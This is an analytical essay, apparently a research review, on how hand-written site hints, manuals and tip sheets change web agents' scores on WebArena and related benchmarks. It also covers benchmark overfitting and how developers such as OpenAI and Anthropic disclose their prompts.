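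The tip accurately describes a way to find a forum, but the agent followed it even when it had already found one. OpenAI's later prompt for the same site has a similar tip, though a newer model may be better at ignoring it when it isn't needed.

Looking through the full list can also be the right approach. In another version of AgentOccam, the model proposed several actions at each step, and a second call to the same model chose the best one. Some tasks involve finding the most suitable forum for a post, and the basic agent often settled too quickly on a poor match. The version with the second call searched by keyword or went through the whole list first. It completed 71 of the 106 forum tasks, compared with 65 for the basic agent and 54 for the agent with SteP's policies. Its overall gain of 2.6 points is also small enough to be chance.

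Two cases are too few to show how often SteP's tips helped or misled the agent. The test may also understate the value of tips about answer format, because the researchers corrected some of WebArena's graders before running it. For example, one map task now accepts both "778m" and "778 m".

### Manuals for live websites

In *WebRetriever*, Dong, Fu and colleagues (2026) tested hints on a much larger scale, using a new benchmark of 1,550 tasks on 800 live websites. One task is to find jobs on the casting site Backstage that are within 500 km of London and suitable for women aged 20 to 50. The agent starts on the right website and can't use a search engine. Most tasks require it only to reach the right page with the right filters, not to extract an answer.

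Six agents attempted 1,000 tasks without help and 1,000 tasks with an operating manual. According to human reviewers, their average success rate was 21.1% without manuals and 29.2% with them. The two sets have only 550 tasks in common, however, so part of the difference could come from the tasks. Dong and colleagues therefore ran two of the agents on each full set both with and without manuals:

| Task set | Agent | Without manuals | With manuals | Hint uplift |
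|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 40.9% | 49.2% | 8.3 points |
| First | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 31.3% | 39.7% | 8.4 points |
| Second | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 41.4% | 50.1% | 8.7 points |
| Second | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 31.9% | 40.1% | 8.2 points |

The standard error is about two points, so these gains are very unlikely to be due to chance. An automatic judge scored the attempts. Its scores matched those of human reviewers about 91% of the time and were slightly higher overall, which shouldn't affect the comparison much because the same judge scored both conditions.

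The manuals are much more specific than OpenAI's tips. For each manual, an agent first attempted the task, and the automatic judge checked the result. If the agent succeeded, people removed the unnecessary steps from its trajectory. If it kept failing, they corrected the trajectory themselves. Gemini 2.5 Pro then turned the cleaned-up trajectory into a manual. A manual is therefore close to a set of directions for the task the agent is about to attempt, whereas a tip sheet for a whole site has to cover tasks its writer may not have thought of.

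Even with the manuals, Gemini failed about half the tasks. A larger improvement would not have been surprising, given how specific the manuals were. Dong and colleagues conclude that agents still have trouble understanding and using outside knowledge. Some of the errors they describe also have little to do with navigation. In one, the screen already showed Stephen Curry's scoring in his most recent basketball game, but Gemini tried to click through to more detail.

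Stronger agents gained about as much as weaker ones. By the human reviewers' scores, success was 7.6 to 8.8 points higher with manuals for all six agents, although their success without manuals ranged from 9.2% to 37.1%. If the manuals had fixed the same share of failures and spoiled the same share of successes for every agent, the best agents would have gained least. Instead, the best agents seem to have been better at using the manuals. Assuming the manuals spoiled no successes, they fixed about 9% of the failures of the weakest agent, SeeAct, and 13% of Gemini's. These shares are rough because the two task sets differ.

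The manuals raised Claude's scores as much as Gemini's, so there is no sign that writing the manuals gave Gemini an advantage.

The manuals helped agents reach a page, which is only part of many real tasks. In a separate set of 100 tasks, agents also had to extract the right information from the page. Gemini reached the right page in 43% of these tasks but completed only 21% of them, and Claude reached it in 34% and completed 16%. Better directions would do little for an agent that reaches the right page but misreads it.

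### Clues from the right answer

An agent can also find the right information and still make the wrong decision. Sakib, Haque and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Do Web Agents Investigate Before They Decide?*, using tasks in which the first page often points to the wrong answer. The tasks use modified copies of WebArena's administration panel and forum, along with an offline copy of Wikipedia. In one task, a customer asks for a refund after returning 15 of 30 orders, which looks like abuse. But the customer's records show that every return was an exchange for a different size, so the agent should approve the refund.

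The researchers ran eight models on 115 tasks, with and without hints. They made the hints by adding keywords from the correct answer to the request. For example, one hint directs the agent to check "the referenced user's actual comments". This is stronger help than a site tip, which might explain how to open any user's page but not that the comments contain the evidence.

The table gives the average change with hints, in percentage points. "Pages visited" is the share of the necessary pages that the agent opened. "Reasoning" is a language model's score for how well the agent's explanation matched the known facts. "Decisions" is the score for the agent's final choice, with partial credit for acceptable alternatives such as passing the case to a person.

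| Site | Tasks | Pages visited | Reasoning | Decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Administration panel | 50 | +16.0 | +7.7 | +11.4 |
| Forum | 30 | +9.0 | +6.2 | +7.9 |
| Wikipedia | 35 | +3.2 | +4.6 | 0.0 |

Hints helped most on the administration panel, where Qwen-3 32B's decision score rose from 32.0% to 57.2%. On Wikipedia, the average decision score didn't improve, and five of the eight models did worse.

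Sakib and colleagues suggest that the Wikipedia tasks are harder because the agent has to reject a convincing story. An edit may be well written and cite a real source, but the evidence against it is in other articles. In their view, hints expose the contradiction, but the agent still can't resolve it.

A simpler explanation is that the agents did not read most of the evidence. Each Wikipedia task requires three or four articles, and the one that opens automatically can count as one of them. Without hints, most models scored about 30% for pages visited, which is roughly what that first article alone would give them. A gain of 3.2 points equals about one more article for every nine tasks. If this explanation is right, the hints failed at the first stage on Wikipedia, and the test shows little about what agents do with contradictory evidence once they have it.

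The score drops on Wikipedia are also weak evidence that hints do harm. The largest drops were 13.0 points for Qwen-3 32B and 10.9 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. With 35 tasks, each drop amounts to only four or five wrong decisions.

The gains on the other two sites are probably somewhat too high, because the researchers tried two kinds of hint and reported whichever did better for each model and site. Even if neither hint had any effect, the better of two scores would tend to be higher than a single score by chance. The lack of improvement on Wikipedia is more notable because the hint scores there were chosen the same way.

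Some agents also made good decisions without the evidence. Without hints, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 70.7% for its decisions on the forum but 28.0% for its reasoning. If an agent has already guessed correctly, a hint that leads it to the evidence can improve its explanation but not its decision score.

Other tasks require more than finding the right page. To detect coordinated editing on Wikipedia, an agent has to notice that three accounts made similar changes to an article within a short time. Decision scores on these tasks averaged 10.2% without hints and stayed low with them. On the administration panel, hints made decisions worse when a customer had asked their bank to reverse a payment.

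### Hints that only the judge sees

*Structured Distillation of Web Agent Capabilities Enables Generalization* also reports a test with and without "hints", but the hints go to a judge that grades the agent's attempts, not to the agent. The researchers used Gemini 3 Pro to produce training data for a much smaller model. Gemini explored WebArena's sites, invented tasks and wrote a hint describing the expected outcome of each one. For example, a hint might say that a software project should contain a new file with a certain name. Gemini then attempted each task without seeing the hint. The judge, also Gemini, used the hint to decide whether the attempt had succeeded, and only successful attempts went into the training data.

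The researchers measured the effect of the notes by training one copy of the small model on 600 trajectories chosen with the notes and another on 600 chosen without them. The first copy completed 37.8% of 381 WebArena test tasks, and the second completed 35.4%. The 2.4-point difference amounts to nine tasks and has a standard error of about 3.5 points, so the notes may have had no effect.

Having a judge at all seems to matter more. The small model completed 41.5% of the tasks when trained on the full training set, which the judge had filtered. Without any filtering, it completed 37.0%, although it had more trajectories to learn from.

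The trained model was tested without hints, so neither difference is a gain from hints. Both are evidence about another use for knowledge of a site: recognising whether an attempt worked. Agents that write their own hints could also use site knowledge this way.

In the same experiment, training raised the small model's score by 10.5 points on WebArena, where it had seen the sites, and by 18.2 points on basic office tasks in ServiceNow, which it had never seen. The model must have learned much that applies across websites, such as how to fill in forms and use menus. An agent that already has those skills probably needs fewer hints about them.

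### What a hint can add

Most of the models in these tests are at least a year old. Researchers have tried hints on newer models in other kinds of tasks, and the results help explain why hints work so unevenly.

In *SciResearch-Eval* (2026), agents run experiments and estimate physical quantities with a simulator that isn't always accurate. The researchers used hints to separate what a model "does not think to" do from what it cannot do. They gave three Claude 5.5 models one of three hints on 66 tasks, with three runs per task. A hint with general advice about scientific practice helped only Opus, and only slightly. A hint to report wider ranges in case the simulator was wrong didn't change any model's score.

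The third hint described a strategy that a rival model, Astra, had used, which was to find conditions in which the simulator is accurate and rely on data from those. The Claude models adopted it. The hint enabled Opus and Sonnet to solve problems where the strategy amounted to heating the sample gently, but it didn't help on a problem with a glued joint, which required reasoning about where things were.

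The same distinction applies to websites. A short tip is enough for an agent that can use an order filter but wouldn't have thought to, but directions to the right page won't teach an agent to recognise a pattern across three accounts. The coordinated editing tasks seem to require abilities that hints don't provide.

A hint also has to contain something the agent doesn't know. *Sanzaru* (2026) tests teams of three agents that have to share information to solve a puzzle. The researchers wrote three hints on how to communicate, each at a different level of detail, but none included anything about the puzzle itself. In a test with GPT-5.6 Luna, none of the three raised the success rate above the rate without a hint.

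The opposite case is *Memphis* (2026), a simulation based on an AI agent's real attempt to have lamps made. The hint includes facts the original agent had to discover, such as where to buy parts, who can wire them, and which stands work well but are hard to find. The model Sol produced an average of 9.2 lamps per trial with the hint and 1.0 without it. The 95% intervals (7.4 to 11.2 and 0.0 to 2.6) don't overlap, but the test used only five versions of the scenario. Without the hint, the agent rejected folding stands as too expensive because it compared their price with that of an electrical part instead of with its budget.

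Few facts about a website are this hard to discover. An agent can find most menu paths with a few clicks, and it can usually go back if it tries the wrong menu. The closest equivalents on WebArena are facts that an agent learns only late in a task, such as having to create a new size before adding it to a product. Tips about these facts probably help more than tips about labels the agent can already see.

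A hint's relevance to the task also matters. Dong and colleagues gave agents a manual for the task at hand, and success rose by about eight points. SteP's policies covered types of task rather than single tasks, and the tip about the alphabetical list led an agent away from a page it had already found. Wang, Wu and colleagues found that learned skills helped GPT-5 only when the scaffold matched them to the current page. A true but irrelevant tip may lower a strong agent's score more than a weak one's, since the strong agent would have completed more of those tasks without it.

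An agent's behaviour also varies a lot from run to run, which makes it hard to tell whether a hint caused a particular failure. *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (2026) measures this variation for agents that search for answers to questions. When Qwen3.5 received the correct answer as a hint, the share of the relevant pages it found rose from 50.4% to 57.9%. When it received a wrong answer, it mentioned that answer in more of its searches, but this mostly didn't lead it further off track. About 64% of the pages found across a run with the wrong hint and a run without a hint appeared in only one of the two, about the same share as for two runs without hints.

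The same caution applies to single trajectories on WebArena, because an agent that takes a strange route with a tip might have taken it without the tip. Task 639 is better evidence than most because the agent's stated reason for leaving the right forum closely matched the tip.

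## Does a score obtained with hints overstate what the agent can do?

An accurate score obtained with hints can still mislead, depending on what people take it to show. OpenAI's agent completed 58.1% of WebArena tasks when given tips for each site. Someone could cite that score as evidence for any of three claims, each of which needs a different kind of test.

| Claim | Test that supports it |
|---|---|
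| The agent can handle an unfamiliar site | No site hints, on sites that are absent from its training |
| The agent can handle a site when someone gives it instructions | Hints, on tasks that the hint writer has not seen |
| This product works on these sites | The product with the hints its customers get, on tasks like theirs |

*Safe and Scalable Web Agent Learning via Recreated Websites* (2026) describes a suitable test of the first claim. The researchers trained agents on synthetic copies of real websites, excluding every site in the test sets. The agents therefore couldn't learn those sites' menus during this training, although the underlying models' earlier training data may have included information about the sites.

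A test of the second claim can use a familiar site, as long as the tasks are new to whoever wrote the hints. *APEX* (2026) reports a version of this test for an agent that keeps its own notes. The agent attempted each WebArena task using only what it had learned from other tasks and had the best overall score of the methods compared. This suggests that its notes help with new tasks on the same sites, but it isn't evidence about new sites.

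For the third claim, removing the hints would make the test less realistic, because customers will have them.

*Structured Distillation of Web Agent Capabilities Enables Generalization* tests a small model on new tasks on WebArena's sites, where it had trained, and on tasks in ServiceNow, which it had never seen. Only the ServiceNow result provides much evidence of how the model performs on unfamiliar sites.

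OpenAI's 58.1% fits the second claim best, provided that the people who wrote the tips hadn't seen the test tasks. Its 87.0% on WebVoyager, where the agent had no tips, is closer to the first. But WebVoyager uses public websites, and the model's training data probably included information about many of them.

### Why SteP's rank could mislead a buyer

*AI Agents That Matter* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2024) objects to using SteP's WebArena score as evidence for the first claim. SteP led the leaderboard at the time with 35.8%, more than ten points ahead of the next agent. The paper argues that SteP led because it "hardcodes policies to solve the specific tasks included in WebArena".

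Their example is the rule for finding a forum user's posts by adding "/user/" and the name to the site's address. The rule would stop working if the site changed its addresses. They add that small risks compound, because an agent may call policies dozens of times in one task. If each call fails independently with probability p, the chance that n calls all succeed is

(1 − p)ⁿ

With a 2% risk per call, 24 calls would all succeed only 62% of the time.

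This part of the argument seems weak when applied to SteP. Its WebArena attempts averaged ten actions, so few can have involved dozens of policy calls, and three calls, each with the same risk of failure, would all succeed 94% of the time. The address rule is also less likely to fail than it seems, because the real Reddit uses the same pattern.

The more serious problem is that SteP's policies cover only the kinds of task in WebArena. Kapoor and colleagues point out that researchers use benchmarks to learn which techniques work, while developers use them to choose an agent for a product. A developer who needs an agent to book train tickets might choose SteP because it topped the leaderboard, although none of its 14 policies covers booking travel.

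Kapoor and colleagues predict that SteP's success rate would be "drastically lower" on completely new sites because none of its policies would work there. That is plausible, but they didn't test it. Some of the instructions would still be useful, such as the advice to add up numbers step by step and to note which pages the agent has already checked.

*SteP* also reports results from another kind of site, a simulated airline booking system that the researchers built. SteP completed 86% of attempts at five tasks, while an agent given a single prompt with examples completed 48%. But someone has to write policies for SteP for each new kind of site, so these results are evidence that it uses instructions well but don't show that it can work without them.

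Kapoor and colleagues concede that SteP's design makes sense for its developers' aim, which differed from WebArena's. SteP's developers wanted an agent that could combine policies to do fixed tasks known in advance. Kapoor and colleagues put the responsibility for preventing shortcuts on benchmark developers, because designing a benchmark without shortcuts is much easier than checking every agent for them.

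They also found errors in SteP's scoring. The test left out eight tasks, some failures were logged as successes, and the forum's posting limit interfered with 30 tasks. These errors probably had little net effect on the score, since AgentOccam's researchers got 33.3% when they reran SteP on all 812 tasks. The main disagreement is therefore over what the score means.

### How general the benchmark is meant to be

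Developers overfit an agent to a benchmark when they adapt it so closely to the test that its score no longer predicts how it will do elsewhere. Kapoor and colleagues note that, in the extreme case, an agent that only looked up stored answers could score 100% on many benchmarks. A held-out set guards against this by testing the agent on material its developers haven't seen.

What a benchmark should hold out depends on how general the agent is supposed to be. Kapoor and colleagues sort 17 agent benchmarks into four levels of generality. They count a benchmark as having a suitable held-out set if it has one or its developers plan to make one.

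| Level | What the benchmark measures | What to hold out | Benchmarks with a suitable set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distribution-specific | One task under fixed conditions, such as grade-school math problems | More examples of the same kind | 1 of 1 |
| Task-specific | One task under changing conditions, such as booking a flight after the site's layout changes | Examples from different conditions | 3 of 6 |
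| Domain-general | Any task in one domain, such as web browsing | Whole tasks | 1 of 8 |
| General-purpose | Tasks in several domains, such as web browsing and robotics | Whole domains | 0 of 2 |

WebArena's developers didn't specify how general the agents it tests should be. Kapoor and colleagues classify the benchmark as domain-general, so they say it should include unseen tasks and sites, such as plane or train bookings, but it didn't. If it is task-specific instead, they say it would need to test agents on changed versions of its sites, which it also didn't do.

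Other web benchmarks come closer to testing how agents perform when the site or its design changes. *Enhancing Web Agents with a Hierarchical Memory Tree* describes Mind2Web's three test sets, which cover new tasks on sites from the training data, new sites in familiar categories, and new categories of site. The newer TimeWarp benchmark tests agents on web designs from successive eras.

Results from trained agents support the concern about SteP. According to *Don't Retrain, Remix* (2026), agents trained on Mind2Web did substantially worse on new sites than on new tasks. Text-based agents trained on one version of TimeWarp's sites were prone to fail when the design changed. However, these agents had learned the sites through training, and a developer can correct a written hint more easily than retrain a model.

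### Manuals for employees

Employers give new employees manuals without doubting that they can do the job, and an agent that follows site tips well is likewise showing a useful ability. Zhou and colleagues seem to have accepted similar reasoning when they built WebArena, because they included copies of the official GitLab and Adobe manuals for agents to consult.

But a manual covers a whole product, and the employee has to find the relevant part. OpenAI's prompt for the forum has only three tips, so whoever wrote it has already done most of the searching. The person who writes a manual also doesn't usually know which tasks the employee's test will include. The comparison therefore supports the second claim when the hints resemble a manual, but it doesn't support the first.

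OpenAI lists its agent's score of 58.1% beside a human score of 78.2%, but this seems to compare an agent that had site tips with people who didn't. Zhou and colleagues gave the five students who set the human score largely the same general guidelines as their own agents, and they mention no site tips.

They were computer science students, though, so they probably had the specialist knowledge that many of the tasks require. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that an average user may not know what a merge request is.

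### Products that include hints

Some companies build site hints into their products, so a test without hints would understate how well those products work for customers. A company whose staff spend all day in Google Sheets should care how well the agent does there with hints, even if the same agent would struggle on an unfamiliar site.

This defence works only if customers get the same hints as the agent in the test. OpenAI's WebArena tips, for example, include the username of a test account, which no customer would need.

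Kapoor and colleagues distinguish the fixed cost of preparing an agent from the variable cost of each run. Writing hints is a fixed cost for each site. It is small per run for a company that uses one site thousands of times, but it could be large for someone who wants an agent to visit hundreds of sites once each. A benchmark with half a dozen sites doesn't show this difference.

A score obtained with hints overstates an agent's ability less if the agent makes the hints itself. If the exploring program in *WebChallenger* mapped a site that its developers had never seen, a good score would support the claim that the agent can handle an unfamiliar site after it has had time to explore.

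### Tasks that leave something out

A score without hints can understate an agent's ability when the grader requires something that the task doesn't mention. *WebChoreArena* (2025), which introduces a benchmark of tedious web tasks, also reviewed 229 WebArena tasks and found problems in 134. Of these, 75 had annotation errors, including ambiguous descriptions, and 59 had grading problems, such as requiring an exact match without telling the agent to give only the answer. The paper estimates that these problems would keep scores from rising much above 80%.

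A format rule can therefore give an agent credit for work it has already done, and wording can matter as much as format. Some WebArena map tasks ask for places "around" a location, but the grader checks for a search that uses the word "near", so an agent that finds the same places with different words can fail. One of the 71 task corrections in *Surfer 2* changes "around" to "near".

Even the prompt for WebArena's plain agent, the usual baseline without site hints, contains a small site hint. One of its two worked examples explains that OpenStreetMap users can search for "restaurants near" a place, which matches the wording the grader expects.

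Hints can't fairly correct every faulty task. Another *Surfer 2* correction changes the expected number of orders from 24 to 21. An agent that counted correctly would fail the original task, and a hint could make it pass only by giving it the wrong number.

Hints can also make comparisons between agents unfair. If one developer explains the unstated rules to its own agent, that agent's score may become a better measure of its ability, but its rivals still face the unclear tasks. The comparison then partly reflects which agents had been given the rules.

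### What the model already knows

An agent run without hints can still use whatever its model learned about the sites in training. *SynWeaver* (2026) reports a test of what one small model, Qwen3-VL-8B, knew about WebArena's interfaces. The researchers made questions about the interface from 200 of the steps they had recorded while another model worked on 226 WebArena tasks. Qwen3-VL-8B answered 74.5% correctly before any special training on the sites and 89.0% afterwards.

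The 74.5% probably overstates the model's knowledge of these sites, because the test doesn't separate familiarity with GitLab or Magento from general knowledge. Most models could guess what a button labelled "Search" does on a site they had never seen. Still, the result makes it hard to treat WebArena as a test on unfamiliar sites, even without hints.

Knowledge from training still differs from knowledge in a tip sheet. If a model learned GitLab's menus in training, every customer who uses GitLab benefits, and nobody had to choose which menus to include. A tip sheet helps only where someone has written one, and its writer may have chosen the tips with the test in mind.

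A model's training data can include the benchmark's tasks. Kapoor and colleagues consider this less serious than overfitting by developers, because a developer can program knowledge of a test task directly into the agent, while training only exposes the model to the task.

### Which hints count as overfitting

Overfitting in the strict sense concerns new tasks on the same sites. One way to measure it is to compare an agent's success rate with hints on two equally difficult sets of tasks:

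G = S on tasks the hint writer saw − S on new tasks

Suppose an agent without hints completes 45% of the tasks the hint writer saw and 45% of new tasks. With hints, it completes 60% of the tasks the writer saw and 52% of the new ones. The hints raise the score by 15 percentage points on the first set but only 7 on the second. The 8-point difference is G, the part of the gain due to overfitting.

A menu path from a manual should leave G near zero, because "My Account > My Orders" helps as much with a new question about past purchases as with one in the benchmark, so it raises both success rates. The hint can still make the agent look better at using other shops' websites than it is. Kapoor and colleagues would count that as overfitting in a broader sense if the benchmark is supposed to measure web browsing in general.

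A hint that supplies a convention the task should have stated works in much the same way. OpenAI's tip that "main" often means "master" would help with any GitLab task with the same unclear wording, including new ones. Since the problem is in the task's wording, the natural fix is to reword the task.

Only the third kind of tip, which someone writes after watching a test task fail, is overfitting in the strict sense, because the writer chose it for its effect on that task. If the agent then passes, that result is weak evidence of how it will do on other tasks. The tip may be true and useful elsewhere, but a collection of tips chosen this way will tend to help more with the test than with new tasks.

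You can't tell from the text alone whether a tip came from a manual or from a list of failed test tasks. Identical tip sheets will produce the same results on average either way, but their origin affects how far an outsider can trust the score as a prediction. The score is a fair estimate for new tasks of the same kind if the writer never saw the test tasks, but it is probably too high if the writer chose the tips by watching the agent fail those tasks.

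According to the SteP paper, earlier agents on WebArena often failed because they couldn't navigate the sites, so SteP added instructions and examples to teach its agent how to solve such tasks. At least some of the hints therefore responded to failures on the benchmark itself, though the paper doesn't identify which ones.

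## What do developers disclose about their hints?

Readers can't judge how far to trust a score without knowing whether the agent had hints and where they came from. Usually only the developer knows this. Developers' disclosures about WebArena hints range from the full text of prompts to a table entry with only a dash.

### Anthropic's first WebArena table

The dash is in Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5, a document that reports the developer's tests of the new model. Anthropic tested three Claude models on WebArena and listed three other systems for comparison.

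| System | Score | Anthropic's note (reworded) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 65.3% | One model with general prompts |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 58.5% | One model with general prompts |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 53.1% | One model with general prompts |
| Claude Code + GBOX | 68.0% | Several agents with prompts for each website |
| DeepSky Agent | 66.9% | Several agents |
| OpenAI's Computer-Using Agent | 58.1% | – |

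In each Claude test, one model chose all the actions. Anthropic states that it did no website-specific prompt engineering for the Claude models. It adds that multi-agent systems with website-specific prompts score higher but are not directly comparable because their architecture differs.

OpenAI had published examples of its agent's site prompts ten months earlier, but readers could easily take the dash to mean that the agent had none. Mentioning the prompts would have helped Anthropic's case, because Sonnet 4.5 beat OpenAI's agent by only 0.4 points without such prompts and might have had a larger lead on equal terms.

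Prompts labeled "general" can still contain advice written for the benchmark, as OpenAI's block of answer rules did. Anthropic doesn't include the text of its prompts in the card's WebArena section. For τ2-bench, a test of customer service agents, it gave Claude extra instructions aimed at its known failures with the standard prompt. Anthropic disclosed that addition and mentions nothing similar for WebArena, which is some evidence that there was none.

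GBOX apparently ran on one of the Claude models in the same table, so its result can be compared with that model's score in Anthropic's test. Steel.dev identifies the model as Sonnet 4.5, based on GBOX's published settings and a log of the run. Sonnet 4.5 scored 58.5% in Anthropic's test and 68.0% in GBOX's system. The site prompts may explain part of this 9.5-point difference, but GBOX also used several agents and a separate tool for locating items on a screenshot.

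### Two systems labelled only "multi-agent"

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 reports a score of 68.0%, again with one model and general prompts. The new table drops GBOX and DeepSky and adds two stronger systems, WebTactix (74.3%) and OAgent (71.6%). The note for each new system is "Multi-agent system", while OpenAI's agent still has a dash. Anthropic still writes that many top systems use website-specific prompts, but a reader can't tell whether WebTactix and OAgent did.

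OAgent did use website-specific hints. Its developers at Ant Group, a Chinese technology company, now call it OpAgent. *OpAgent* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a "human-in-the-loop" method used to write guidelines tailored to each WebArena site. The code's documentation (CodeFuse, *OpAgent*, 2026) describes a function that loads tips for the shop, the administration panel or the map, depending on the page's address. Anthropic may not have known this when it made the table. The developers announced their score on January 22, 2026, but didn't release the paper until February 14, and the system card also came out in February.

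Guo and colleagues describe their method as consistent with earlier work on ColorBrowserAgent and IBM's CUGA. This is weak evidence that CUGA also had website-specific hints, although the comparison may have meant only that people helped to improve CUGA.

OpAgent's developers report no score for the full system without its tips. They did train and test a smaller model, Qwen3-VL-32B, without any advice specific to WebArena, so that they could credit its improvement to training rather than to prompts. The share of tasks it completed at least once in five attempts rose from 27.4% to 38.1%. This doesn't show how OpAgent would do without tips, because most of its components run on Gemini 3 Pro, a much stronger model.

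The project page for *WebTactix* describes its method in some detail and doesn't mention site tips. The system explores several possible actions in parallel, assigns a planning agent to each resulting page, and has another agent choose the most promising branch. None of this requires knowledge of a particular site, but the project page doesn't rule out site tips. CUGA's developers didn't mention them either.

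A table of systems needs separate columns for multiple agents and site hints, because a system can have one without the other. OpenAI gave site hints to a single model, while WebTactix may be a multi-agent system without any.

### What else differs between the scores

Hints are only one of the differences between Opus 4.6 and the two systems above it.

| | Claude Opus 4.6 | OpAgent | WebTactix |
|---|---|---|---|
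| Score | 68.0% | 71.6% | 74.3% |
| Site hints | None | Tips for each site | None mentioned |
| Model | Opus 4.6 for everything | Gemini 3 Pro, plus a trained Qwen model that locates items on the page | DeepSeek-V3.2 in several roles |
| View of the page | Screenshots and page code | Screenshots | Simplified accessibility tree |
| Basis of the score | Average of five runs | Number of runs not stated | 799 tasks, leaving out 13 without a valid result |
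| Model that judges whether an answer's meaning is right | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Not stated | Not stated |

The last row matters because a different judge may accept different answers. Anthropic replaced WebArena's original judge, GPT-4, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and rewrote the judging instructions. The newer judge may well be more accurate, but Anthropic gives no score with the original one, so it isn't clear whether the change raised the scores, or by how much. Anthropic's description of the table implies that the new judge and the five-run average apply to every system in it. That is unlikely, because the other systems' scores match those their developers had already published.

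Letting an agent try more than one approach can also raise its score substantially. Opus 4.6 completed 68.0% of tasks in an average run, but 74.0% at least once in five runs. That six-point gain is almost as large as WebTactix's lead. WebTactix may get some of the same benefit within a single run by trying several branches, though it has to identify the successful branch itself.

Anthropic is therefore right that the scores are not directly comparable, but architecture is only part of the reason, and the table omits the other reasons.

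### The WebArena leaderboard

WebArena's developers keep a public leaderboard in a spreadsheet, which had 41 entries for the full benchmark in late 2025. It has columns for model size, whether the system is open, where the result came from and notes, but none for hints.

The notes do cover one general hint, the instruction to stop if a task seems "not achievable". Zhou and colleagues found that it lowered GPT-4's score, which the leaderboard lists as 14.9% without the instruction and 11.7% with it.

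Without these notes, readers could wrongly conclude from the leaderboard that GPT-4o, the newer model, did worse than GPT-4. GPT-4o is listed at 13.1% and GPT-4 at 14.9%, but only GPT-4o was given the instruction in those runs. When both models had it, GPT-4o scored 1.4 points higher, a difference small enough to be chance.

Developers do not disclose site hints as consistently. SteP's entry has the note "High-level plans are derived by human", which at least shows that people helped. OpenAI's entry has only a pointer to a system card, and the entries for GBOX and CUGA have no notes.

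The leaderboard entry for TTI, a trained agent that scored 26.1%, also has no note. *Thinking vs. Doing* (2025), the paper that introduced TTI, prints a WebArena prompt with a block headed "Web navigation hints". Guo and colleagues cite TTI as an example of methods that often rely on "hand-crafted tips or site-specific instructions". They don't specify which of the two TTI used, and the leaderboard doesn't show it either.

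Since September 2024, developers have had to submit raw trajectories with their results, showing what the agent saw and did at each step. They don't have to include the prompt. If an agent goes straight to a page that is hard to find, it may have been given a hint, or its model may have learned the site's menus in training, and readers can't tell which from the trajectory alone.

Steel.dev keeps a more detailed table of WebArena results, which lists the models each system used, their estimated sizes, and whether the weights and code are public. This table has no field for site hints either. Its entry for OpAgent names the two models and explains their roles but doesn't mention the tips.

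For some systems, there is almost nothing to check. Steel.dev found no public source for DeepSky's 66.9% apart from the leaderboard itself.

### A developer that published scores without its hints

ColorBrowserAgent, from the phone maker OPPO, is a rare case where the developers wrote site tips by hand and also tested the agent without them. Wang and colleagues had people study the agent's failures and write 52 tips from them about how the sites work. The team finalized the set before the tests.

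On WebArena-Lite, the agent completed 72.6% of the 165 tasks with the tips and 65.4% without the component that supplies them. The 7.2-point gap is about 12 tasks and has a standard error of roughly five points, so it could be due to chance. The tip writers may also have already watched the agent fail some of these tasks, because WebArena-Lite is a subset of WebArena.

Their other test is stronger evidence. They gave the agent the same 52 tips on WebChoreArena, which has longer and harder tasks on WebArena's sites. They had written the tips without using any information about these tasks.

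| Site | Number of tips | Without tips | With tips | Hint uplift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shop | 9 | 38.5% | 43.6% | 5.1 points |
| Administration panel | 18 | 52.2% | 58.7% | 6.5 points |
| Forum | 5 | 27.5% | 44.0% | 16.5 points |
| GitLab | 13 | 33.9% | 53.5% | 19.6 points |
| All tasks | 52 | 34.4% | 47.4% | 13.0 points |

(The total of 52 includes seven tips for the map. The overall success rates are lower than the site figures would suggest, probably because they include tasks that span several sites.)

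A gain of 13 points is too large to be chance on a benchmark with several hundred tasks. It also can't come from tips that fit only the tasks their writers had seen, so it is good evidence that the agent can use written instructions on new tasks, though not that it can handle a new site. The number of tips doesn't seem to matter much. The forum had the fewest tips and the second-largest gain, while the administration panel had the most tips and gained only 6.5 points.

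These results are much better than AgentOccam's, which did slightly worse with SteP's policies than without them. One likely reason is that Wang and colleagues wrote their tips to address the failures of the agent they were testing, whereas SteP's policies were written for a different agent. ColorBrowserAgent also runs on GPT-5, which is probably better at ignoring unneeded advice than AgentOccam's GPT-4 Turbo.

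Wang and colleagues report that the agent scored 71.2% on the full WebArena benchmark with tips, but they don't report a score without them. If the tips added about seven points there too, the agent would have scored around 64% without them, slightly behind Opus 4.5 instead of six points ahead.

### The record in late 2026

Few large developers appear in recent WebArena results. The newest entries in Steel.dev's table in late November 2026 were two versions of NVIDIA's Nemotron 3.5 Bolt, reported in October. The compressed version scored 50.9% and the full version 50.3%. The entries list the number of tasks tested (all 812) and the step limit (100 per task), but include no information about prompts.

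Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5, from February 2026, scored 58.9%. Steel.dev notes that it worked through the browser without external tools, but again gives no details of the model's prompt. The latest entry for one of OpenAI's own agents is from January 2025, and the only Google entry is Gemini Pro, which scored 7.1% in December 2023.

The table includes several systems that used site hints but omits two of the best results reported without them. It leaves out the Claude scores from Anthropic's system cards, including a 68.0% that would tie for fourth place. It also leaves out the 75.7% that Oyamada and colleagues report for cotomi Act, which had format clarifications but no site hints.

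On the desktop benchmark OSWorld, OpenAI disclosed more than Anthropic. It published the universal prompt its agent used to score 38.1%. Anthropic reports a score of 66.3% for Opus 4.5, averaged over five runs, and gives the screen resolution, the 100-step limit and the amount of reasoning the model could do. It says it followed the benchmark's default settings, which may include the prompt, but it doesn't describe the prompt.

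### Who disclosed what

The table covers the main results with hand-written site hints, along with some where the developer used none or doesn't say. "Code public" means the developer has released the agent's code, which may include the text of the hints.

| Developer and agent | Benchmark | Score | Site hints used | Hint text published | Score without hints published |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Computer-Using Agent | WebArena | 58.1% | Yes | Examples for five sites | No |
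| OpenAI, Computer-Using Agent | OSWorld | 38.1% | No, universal tips only | Yes | No run without the universal tips |
| OpenAI, Computer-Using Agent | WebVoyager | 87.0% | No | None to publish | Yes, the same score |
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.5 | WebArena | 65.3% | No | None to publish | Yes, the same score |
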